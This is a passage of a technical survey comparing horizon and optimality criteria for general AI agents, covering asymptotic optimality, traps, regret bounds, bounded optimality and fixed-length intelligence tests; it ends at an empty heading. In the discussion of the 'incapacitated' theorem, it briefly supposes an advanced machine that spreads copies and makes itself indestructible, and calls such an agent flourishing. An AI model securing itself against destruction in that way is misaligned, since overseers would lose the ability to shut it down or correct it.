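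The prize game supports this distinction. An agent with a deadline at cycle 5 collects 0.8, which is the best possible result by its own standard, even if a more patient judge would have preferred it to wait. The agent with the moving window gets nothing. In every cycle from the second onwards, it would have preferred collecting at once to what actually happens, so it fails by its own standard as well as by the judge's. The short window alone doesn't explain this failure, because the agent also wrongly predicts that it will collect in the next cycle. One that predicted its own behaviour correctly could get 2/3.

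Time inconsistency is therefore an argument only against moving windows, not against bounded-horizon criteria in general. A ten-year test scored at the end has a fixed deadline. But if a judge asks every January what the machine expects to deliver by the following January, the window moves, and the judge may keep giving high marks to a machine that never delivers anything.

### When a long plan agrees with an endless one

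In some environments, the best plan for a long enough finite period begins the same way as the best plan for an endless one. The best-understood examples are *finite Markov decision processes*. These have finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action alone determine the reward and the chances of each next state. A board game with dice is one if the board position includes everything that affects the rest of the game.

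Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The proof needs to consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. Each policy's discounted total is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies' totals are either always equal or equal for only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values across all pairs of policies, the ranking stops changing, so the policy that is best there remains best as γ approaches 1. Such a policy also has the highest possible limiting average, but a policy with the highest limiting average may not be Blackwell-optimal, as the slow starter shows.

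Grand-Clément and Petrik add that there is a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell-optimal. They show how to calculate an upper bound on it when all rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. In a known environment of this kind, an agent with a fixed γ above the bound, and therefore a finite effective horizon, does as well as possible by the long-run criteria that Blackwell optimality implies.

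Turnpike theorems establish something similar for deadlines. The name comes from comparing a long plan to a long drive, which mostly follows the motorway wherever it ends. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves that, with discounting, the best first decision for a distant enough deadline is also a best decision with no deadline. Piunovskiy (2021) explains in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* that only the decisions near the end of the plan may differ, and that the length of this final stretch doesn't depend on the length of the plan.

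The proof also shows roughly how long the plan has to be. With finitely many states and actions, every suboptimal decision in the endless problem falls short of the best by at least some amount Δ. As the deadline moves further away, the estimated value of each state approaches its value in the endless problem. Once the remaining error is below Δ/2, no suboptimal decision can look best. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error with k steps left is at most 20 × 0.95^k, so 117 steps are enough if Δ is 0.1, and 207 if Δ is 0.001.

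*Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (2025) points out that this justifies the *rolling-horizon* method, in which an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The method uses a moving window, like the agent that never collects its prize, but it is safe in these environments if the window is long enough. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* adds that the necessary length is finite for any fixed γ, but in almost all such environments it grows without limit as γ approaches certain values. For values below 1, Piunovskiy's argument implies that this can happen only where two decisions become almost equally good, so that Δ shrinks towards zero.

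Without discounting, Piunovskiy also requires that the extra reward from one more step become the same in every state as the plan gets longer. Jonsson's alternating streams violate this condition because an extra step is worth 1 or 0 depending on where the agent is. With c = 0.4, the best first choice switches every time the deadline moves by one step, however far away the deadline is. Both choices have the same limiting average, so the switching does no harm by that standard. But Piunovskiy notes that without the condition, the connection between long plans and the best average may fail completely.

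### Average and discounted reward in the distant future

Hutter's 2006 paper has a result that doesn't require finitely many states. It compares the average reward over the first k cycles with the discounted average of the rewards from cycle k onwards, where the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum. If both averages converge as k grows, they have the same limit, for any stream of rewards. That limit is 0.9 for the steady agent and 1.0 for the exploring agent, whatever the discount. The choice of discount made a large difference when a judge applied it from cycle 1, but it doesn't affect the level each agent eventually reaches.

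Requiring both the average reward and the discounted value to converge is demanding, because one can converge without the other. Consider a stream with one reward of 1, two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on. Its average approaches 1/2. With a constant γ, however, the discounted value of the future swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the effective horizon. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows with the agent's age and the value converges to 1/2. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, the average never converges, but the value under the near-harmonic discount, whose horizon grows even faster, converges to 1/2.

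Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. Quadratic weights, which he recommends in the same paper, meet both conditions.

The result concerns the level of reward an agent eventually reaches, not how long it takes to get there. In the prize game both limits are 0 for every policy, so the two criteria agree, but neither ranks any policy above another.

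### Why an open-ended world may be different

Hutter regards the real world as neither fully observable nor *ergodic*. An ergodic world is, roughly, one where an agent can always get back to where it was, and Hutter gives the loss of an arm as an example of something that can't be undone. Many of the convenient theorems about long-run averages don't apply to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world or can't undo its mistakes.

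The prize game is fully observable, but Blackwell's theorem also assumes finitely many states. The game has infinitely many because every cycle offers a new prize, so the theorem doesn't apply. Many real decisions have a similar structure. An astronomer who postpones a survey until next year may have a better telescope by then, and the same will be true the year after.

The theorem would apply if the part of the world an agent can affect has only finitely many states, but it might not be much use if their number is enormous. Suppose the prize stops growing in cycle 1,000,000. The game is now finite, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to collect in exactly that cycle. But a discounting agent will wait that long only if γ is above 1 − 1/999,999², which corresponds to an effective horizon of about a trillion cycles. At one cycle per second, that horizon is more than 30,000 years, while the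 wait itself is less than twelve days. An agent that collected in cycle 1,000, after about 17 minutes, would lose less than 0.001 of reward, but it would not be optimal in the long run.

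## What learning agents can be guaranteed, eventually and by a given date

An agent can work out a Blackwell-optimal policy only if it knows how its environment behaves. A learning agent has to find that out, and in the meantime it will lose reward that a better-informed agent would have collected. Nobody can guarantee that it will act optimally from the first step, but theorists can sometimes prove that it will do so eventually, or that it will have lost no more than a certain amount of reward by a given date.

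### Optimal in the end

*Asymptotic optimality* is a promise about "eventually". Suppose an agent has reached step t. Let V(t) be the value of its policy from there on, meaning the discount-weighted average of the rewards it can expect from step t onwards. Let V\*(t) be the value of the best policy from the same point. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class,

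V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap disappears:

(1/n) × [the sum of V\*(t) − V(t) for t = 1 to n] → 0 as n → ∞.

Suppose one slot machine pays out three times in four and another once in four. An agent plays the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise. It makes only 20 bad plays in its first million steps, so it meets the weak standard. It fails the strong one because, with γ = 0.95, each bad play lowers its value at that moment by 0.025, however late the play comes.

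In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that no agent can meet the strong standard in every deterministic environment that a computer can simulate, if a computer can also calculate the agent's discount. In their proof, the agent can go up for a reward of 1/2 or down for nothing. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop going down many times in a row, since every such run would lower its value by a fixed amount. Now suppose that after this point, a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. With γ = 0.95, the run needs only five unrewarded steps. The agent never makes such a run, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while always going down would have a value of about 0.77.

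The weak standard lets an agent keep exploring, provided it does so less and less often, but no deterministic program can meet it. For any such program, someone can build an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The program never gets a reward, while another policy would get 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter don't think this matters much in practice, because the environment has to be about as complicated as the agent and the world is not usually designed to defeat it. They see a difficulty if the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two could then become more complicated without end.

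Agents that no computer can run do better, but how well they do depends on the discount. For a constant γ, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak standard. At step k, it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random exploration that lasts about log k steps. Its first million steps include about 14 bursts on average, totaling roughly a hundred steps. The rest of the time, it goes through a fixed list of environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen.

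They prove that no agent meets even the weak standard with quadratic weights, whose horizon grows with the agent's age. The agent has to explore for a whole horizon to rule out a reward hidden behind a long run of bad actions. That takes about a thousand steps at step 1,000 and about a million at step 1,000,000. This exploration uses up a fixed share of the agent's life, so the average gap never disappears.

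Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the proofs against the strong standard and against quadratic weights cover only deterministic policies. It also proves a similar guarantee for a randomized agent with any discount. The agent uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a whole effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The chance that its value is far below the best possible falls toward zero over time, although the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever. A long goal horizon therefore does not rule out every guarantee of this kind.

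### An agent that never quite stops exploring

Randomness also makes the strong standard achievable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq starts with a probability for every computable environment, including ones that involve chance. It usually takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, but it sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps that it expects to teach it the most about its environment.

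The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step, up to a maximum probability that falls quickly as expeditions get longer. The maximum is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for each step of a ten-step one. Inq's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount. As it learns, its chance of exploring falls to zero, and so does the reward it loses by exploring.

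The 2011 proof doesn't apply to random agents because it relies on the agent being deterministic, so that at each step it either explores or doesn't. If a deterministic agent keeps making long explorations, its value keeps dropping by an amount that doesn't shrink towards zero, and if it stops, it may miss a change. A random agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. Its expected loss then shrinks towards zero, while its expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit.

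No computer can run Inq, and Cohen and colleagues note that the argument about an environment with a copy of the agent extends to programs that use randomness. For example, an environment could compute which of two actions the program is less likely to take and reward only that one. The program would receive an average reward of at most about 1/2 per step, while a policy that always chose the rewarded action would receive 1.

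Inq also needs a bounded goal horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps must hold nearly all of the remaining discount weight at every age. A constant γ satisfies this. For example, at γ = 0.95 the next 90 steps always hold 99% of the weight. The proof shows that for any fixed k, Inq's predictions about the next k steps become accurate as it ages, but they may not if k grows with its age. If the error in predicting k steps ahead at age t were k/(k + t), then for k = 10 it would fall to about 1% by step 1,000 and keep falling. But if the agent always had to predict as many steps ahead as it had already lived, the error would stay at 1/2. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without limit can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

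The guarantee is therefore less about long-run performance than its name suggests. With γ = 0.95, V(t) depends almost entirely on the 90 steps after t, so saying that the gap disappears is nearly the same as saying that Inq will do almost as well as possible on any 90-step test that starts late enough.

### Failures that don't count

Asymptotic optimality has no deadline, so an agent that does nothing useful for its first billion steps and acts perfectly afterwards meets the strong standard. The theorem about Inq therefore doesn't show how well it does in its first thousand steps. Cohen and colleagues ran simulations to compare approximations of Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp. Each agent had to find a reward dispenser in a grid. On a 10 by 10 grid, all three performed about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp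 and better than Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampler acted at random whenever it guessed that the dispenser was too far away for its six-step look-ahead.

An agent can also fail permanently and still count as asymptotically optimal. A *trap* is a low-reward situation that the agent cannot escape. V\*(t) is the value of the best policy from the agent's current situation, so it drops when the agent enters a trap. In Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, every policy earns zero after the questioner shoots the player, so the dead player is asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning agents in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

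An asymptotically optimal agent cannot be counted on to avoid traps, even when it could. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

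The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent tries everything. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action seven times, keeps getting the opportunity to try it again and never does. There is a computable environment that matches the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth attempt. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this out, and an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't ignore the possibility forever. It must make an eighth attempt, and by the same argument a ninth and a tenth. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% over a hundred attempts and 0.004% over a thousand.

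The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that already had such a reward would have nothing to gain by trying anything else. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. The theorem also requires the danger to recur. There must be a situation that the agent can recognize and meets infinitely often, in which some fixed plan always has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the situation must recur in a fixed share of all steps.

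The result is less bad than the word "incapacitated" suggests, because formally the word means only that the agent can no longer destroy itself, even if it tries. This describes a person locked in a padded cell, but also a machine that has made itself indestructible. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities too. That is plausible for people, who can hurt themselves with a pen, but less clear for a machine with copies in a thousand places. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a flourishing agent that meets the strong standard. It does rule out an agent that meets the standard, always remains able to destroy itself, and is never destroyed.

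One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested the idea, which by the strong standard he should have done.

AIXI can avoid this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Hutter once conjectured that it met the weak standard, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a simpler agent whose discount factor is 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A doubtful one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. At the first step, trying the doubtful action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so some exploration is worthwhile. But if it tries the action at step 100 and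 gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would lower its expected value to 0.455 or less, so it gives up. If the action starts giving a reward at step 200, the agent will miss out on 1/2 at every step from then on.

The agent made no mistake by its own discounted standard, because a small chance of a better future didn't justify a certain loss now, but it fails completely by the standard of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues side with the agent, at least where exploration could be fatal.

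They propose a more modest guarantee for an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When Mentee expects to learn a lot by exploring, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. This proof also requires a bounded goal horizon. In a simple simulation with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is too weak to define superintelligence, since an agent could satisfy it by only matching its mentor.

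### Scores that any behaviour can earn

A finite lifetime removes the problem of endless delay but can create another if the judge averages an agent's results over all computable environments. In the Legg-Hutter score, the weights in this average depend on the judge's choice of programming language, or *universal machine*. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much harm a bad choice can do.

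Suppose an agent lives for m steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, at each step. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits. Wherever one of these bits is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. All patterns of swaps have the same weight. If m is 3, the eight patterns turn the actions 1, 0, 1 into each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, and they do the same to 0, 0, 0. The agent's actions during its lifetime therefore have no effect on its expected reward, so every policy gets the same score, which is also the highest possible.

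This works only for a finite lifetime, but it is a weaker argument against bounded horizons than it looks, because the machine is peculiar, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it must be built for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives one step longer, the machine does not interfere with its last action, and some policies can again do better than others.

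Leike and Hutter's other construction works for any lifetime, including an endless one. It starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. They choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, this environment looks the same as the ordinary ones, so experience never weakens the agent's belief in the punishment. AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

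Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI scores highest on the machine it was built for, but may score close to the minimum on another.

The two constructions differ greatly in how far they depart from an ordinary machine. One measure is the number of extra bits a program needs to make the strange machine act like the ordinary one. The action-swapping machine requires m extra bits, which is a million for a lifetime of a million steps. The punishing machine requires about log₂(1/ε), or 7 bits if ε is 0.01, no matter how long the agent lives. A rule that allowed only machines within 100 bits of some reference machine would exclude the action-swapping machine for every lifetime over 100 steps, but would still allow the punishing one. Leike and Hutter point out that such a rule just moves the problem to the choice of the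 reference machine.

The results therefore count mainly against universal priors. A longer lifetime makes the action-swapping machine easier to exclude, but even an endless one doesn't stop the punishing machine. A very short horizon can even help. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting bits if it maximizes only the next reward, since a threat of future punishment can't influence it. Criteria such as Ngo's and the one by Genewein and colleagues also avoid the problem by comparing a machine with people on human tasks. The choice of tasks could still bias such a test, but everyone could see the list and object.

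Dropping the weights altogether doesn't work. Without them, we could call a policy optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this definition. At the point where two policies first act differently, each choice has a computable environment that rewards it with 1 forever and the other choice with 0 forever, so each policy does better than the other in some environment.

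Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of time. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward before it knows much about its environment, so it relies on its initial beliefs and may never test them. BayesExp explores enough to become weakly asymptotically optimal, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap, and because BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

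### Losses up to a given date

*Regret* measures what an agent has lost by a particular step. After m steps, it is

R(m) = (the most that any policy could expect to earn in m steps) − (what the agent can expect to earn).

There is no discount, and nothing after step m counts. Suppose the best policy earns 1.0 in every cycle from the start. The steady agent earns 0.9, so its regret is 0.1m. The exploring agent falls 0.8 short of the best policy in each of its first 80 cycles and matches it afterwards, so its regret stays at 64. The two regrets are equal at m = 640, the crossing point found earlier. The exploring agent has *sublinear* regret, meaning its average regret per step falls towards zero.

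Unlike asymptotic optimality, a regret bound can limit how much an agent will have lost by a given date. The thesis cites one for finite Markov decision processes with S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an algorithm's regret after t steps is at most d × S × √(A × t), where d is the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other. If there are 20 states and four actions and d is 10, the bound is 400√t. This is uninformative before step 160,000, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. By step 16 million, it limits the average loss to 0.1 per step. An agent may learn much faster than this, since the bound covers the worst case.

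A *sample-complexity* bound limits the number of steps at which an agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. As of Leike's 2016 thesis, the best known bound was proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon fivefold, from 20 steps to 100, but multiplies the bound by 125, so under this bound a more patient agent gets its guarantee much later.

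Neither kind of guarantee holds when the environment may contain traps. In one environment, turning left on the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and turning right to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. After m steps, an agent that always turns left has a regret of m in the second environment. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. No amount of intelligence helps, because the agent must make the only choice that matters before it has any information about which environment it is in.

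To exclude such cases, Leike assumes that environments are *recoverable*. If an agent behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy, the value it has permanently lost must shrink towards zero the later it switches. He proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected value approaches the best possible has sublinear regret, provided that its discount weights are positive and decreasing and its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

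A constant γ meets those conditions but makes recovery very hard. Suppose a mistake leaves an agent 20 unrewarded steps away from a place where it can earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses 64% of its value during the walk back, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The loss would shrink only if recovery became faster and faster. Leike therefore suggests weights of e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows slowly. With these weights, the loss is about 61% at step 100 but only 1% at step 1,000,000. Quadratic weights would make the horizon grow too fast, because the agent might keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring.

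Discounting and limit criteria can therefore rank the same agents differently. Discounting by a constant γ from the first step puts almost all the weight on an early stretch that has no effect on a limit criterion. Leike's thesis gives an example with 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99. One of the others always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. For a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.95, the best plan is to play the first machine forever, losing 0.01 per step compared with the best machine. A Thompson sampler tries the unknown machines until it finds the one that pays, and loses about 50 on average in the search. After 100 steps, the Bayesian has lost 1 and the Thompson sampler about 50. The Thompson sampler catches up at around step 5,000 and stays ahead from then on.

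A regret bound gives guarantees both for the long run and by a given date, so it is more informative than a guarantee about the limit alone. It is as easy to use for 100 steps as for a million, but someone still has to choose the date, as with any bounded-horizon criterion.

### When the horizon is part of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has built a research programme on how an agent's regret behaves as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For each γ below 1, there is a finite effective horizon and a definite loss to bound. Traps are a central problem in this research, and one solution uses a mentor. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret finite if it sees the whole state of an environment with finitely many states and its mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action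 in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there.

Kosoy has also proposed a measure of *goal-directed intelligence*. In the Legg-Hutter score the environments supply the rewards, but Kosoy's judge looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make sense of what the agent does. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to an entire history. Any deadline or discount is therefore part of the goal that the judge attributes to the agent. In its simplest form, the measure gives an agent at least g bits of intelligence if there are some goal and beliefs for which every program that does at least as well has a length of at least

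K(U) + D + g.

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest description of the goal, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a universal prior.

On this view, the steady agent and the exploring agent might be equally intelligent but have different goals. The judge could attribute a goal with a deadline at cycle 100 to one and a goal with a deadline at cycle 1,000 to the other. A later deadline doesn't by itself count in an agent's favor. Moving it from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000,000 adds at most about 20 bits to the description of the goal, so the agent has to outperform programs up to 20 bits longer to get the same result.

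A short horizon doesn't make a high score easy to get either. An agent that always rests at the bottom of the playground slide perfectly achieves the goal of resting, but so does a program a few bits long, so the agent gets no credit. The score depends on how hard it is to write a program that achieves the goal equally well, whether the goal's horizon is short or infinite.

But a short program can take a very long time to run. One that examined every possible game would play perfect chess if it had enough time. This form of the measure sets no time limit, so even the world's best chess computer would get little credit for its play. The much simpler program would do at least as well, even if it took longer than the life of the universe to make a move.

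## Limits on computing time and tests that have to end

A short program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game would run out of time and lose under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argued from cases like this that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for AI. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. But the world changes while the agent works out which action that is, so such an agent can exist only in the simplest environments.

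A weaker standard only requires a program to eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian reject this too, because a chess program could meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. Another option is to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision, but that choice also takes thought and is often harder than the original decision.

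### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian instead compare whole programs. Let M be a machine, L(M) the finite set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in the environments E. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

the l in L(M) that maximizes V(l, M, E).

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them gets the best results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which. Because the standard compares only programs that the machine can run, at least one always meets it.

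"Bounded" describes the machine, not the period over which the judge counts results. V can depend on the agent's entire history, so a judge can use a ten-minute deadline or an average over an endless future and look for the best program under either.

A finite machine always has a best program, but that program may not behave sensibly. In Hutter's game with a growing prize, an agent that weighs every future cycle equally has no best policy, because it can always get a larger prize by waiting one more cycle. A machine with finite memory can't count forever, so one of its programs waits longest before collecting the prize. That program is bounded-optimal, but on a machine with 8 megabytes of memory it could wait for a number of cycles that is millions of digits long.

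Limited memory can also change how agents behave when they know which step is last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can compute without limit, the only stable outcome is betrayal in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that mostly cooperative play can be stable if the players are simple machines with limited memory.

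### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sorts the letter into a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, or it jams. Suppose the machine has three ways of reading a postcode.

| Procedure | Running time | Expected value of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
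| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after eight seconds, the best program runs C alone. Now suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a signal lets the machine act immediately on the best answer it has. If the machine runs A, B and C in order, it finishes A after 2 seconds and B after 7, and never has time to finish C. It has a 50% chance of using A's answer and a 30% chance of using B's, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running C alone has an expected value of only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the letter usually arrives before C finishes.

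In this small example, B alone is also worth 0.25. A sequence clearly did better in a larger simulation, where the machine could choose from 40 neural networks. Their accuracy rose with running time, from 59% at one second to 99% at five seconds. At the best rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's lead grew when the gaps between letters varied more.

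The length of the evaluation period makes no difference here. Programs start afresh on each letter and the total value is the sum over all letters, so the program with the higher expected value on one letter also has the higher expected value on ten million. Russell and Subramanian expected time to matter more for agents that learn. A learning agent with too little memory to settle on one lasting program has to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it becomes outdated.

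### What "asymptotic" means for a program

Finding the very best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V\* is a program's worst result across all environments of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. A route planner for delivery vans would qualify if, when run on a machine three times as fast, it did at least as well on every round with more than 50 stops as any rival did on the original machine.

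In this example, the number of stops grows, but each round can end the same afternoon. Asymptotic optimality concerns a single environment as time goes on, and an agent can achieve it even if it does nothing for the first billion steps. If only the first thousand steps count, such an agent earns nothing however fast its machine is, so it fails Russell and Subramanian's standard whenever a rival earns something. They also define a version based on average results, in which no quantity grows. Neither version supports judging agents by their long-run performance.

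They also show how to cope with an unknown deadline. A *universal program* runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival finishes its answer at time t. The first deadline of at least t is less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including it total less than 4t. The universal program, on a machine four times as fast, therefore has an answer at least as good before time t.

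With the three postcode readers, the universal program runs A twice and then C. On the faster machine, it finishes A after half a second and C after 2.75 seconds. Its expected value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

Not knowing the deadline slows a program by at most a factor of four, provided the program can stop at a signal or when it reaches a target quality. This bound applies to thinking about one problem, not to learning by acting. A faster machine wouldn't help Legg and Hutter's exploring agent, which has to try actions and see what happens.

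### An agent that its environment computes

Bounded optimality still places the machine outside the world, where nothing can damage it or slow it down. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove this separation in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can change them. Then they let the environment compute the agent as well. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a pattern of cells that follows the same rules as everything around it.

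The environment now determines how much the agent can compute, so the definition needs no separate limit on computing time. It limits only the length of the agent's initial program, to the number of bits its programmers are prepared to write. The best initial program is the one with the highest expected value of

γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + γ₃u₃ + …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how well things are going at each step. The weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on, which Orseau and Ring call the horizon function, add up to 1. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that somebody still has to choose these weights. For maximum farsightedness, he suggests the universal discount that Hutter prefers.

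The horizon function sets the horizon over which the judge evaluates the agent. Orseau and Ring note that the best agent need not contain this function in any form. In their example, the agent has a "heart", a pattern of cells that moving patterns from outside can destroy. The utility is 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. To protect the heart, the agent may have to learn how the other patterns move.

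The choice of weights can matter a great deal in this example. With quadratic weights, an agent whose heart lasts n steps scores n/(n + 1). An agent certain to lose its heart after 99 steps therefore scores 0.99, which is higher than the 0.98 scored by an agent with a 98% chance of keeping it forever and a 2% chance of losing it immediately.

Embedding an agent in its environment also rules out some long-run guarantees. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment that contains the agent's code can always give one particular agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent, computable or not, can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

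### Trials of a fixed length

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, turns the Legg-Hutter score into a test that a computer can run. The score's cap on total reward doesn't work for this, because the tester can't tell whether a randomly chosen environment stays within it. Discounting would let the tester stop once the remaining rewards hardly counted, but it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has usually learnt the most.

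With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, for example, 99% of the weight falls in the first 4,603 cycles. If the tester stops there, the last tenth of the trial carries about 0.6% of the weight, compared with 10% in an undiscounted trial of the same length. Legg and Veness therefore chose fixed-length trials in which every cycle counts equally.

The test environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. An environment may use at most 1,000 computing steps per cycle, and the tester discards programs that exceed this limit. Rewards range from −100 to 100. Every program runs once as written and once with the signs of its rewards flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

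Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which acts at random
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations
3. Q(0), a simple learning algorithm
4. Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0)
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans with it

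In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Like the exploring agent, MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly but end up the strongest. Legg and Veness tried to make it score as well in short trials but failed. When they used discounting instead, the results resembled those of shorter trials.

Legg and Veness suggest that even tests of 100,000 cycles may be too short to show whether the more complicated agents have reached their best level. In trials of 50,000 cycles, they found that letting MC-AIXI learn larger models stopped helping beyond a certain size, but they couldn't tell whether larger models would help in a longer trial.

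### A test that can stop at any moment

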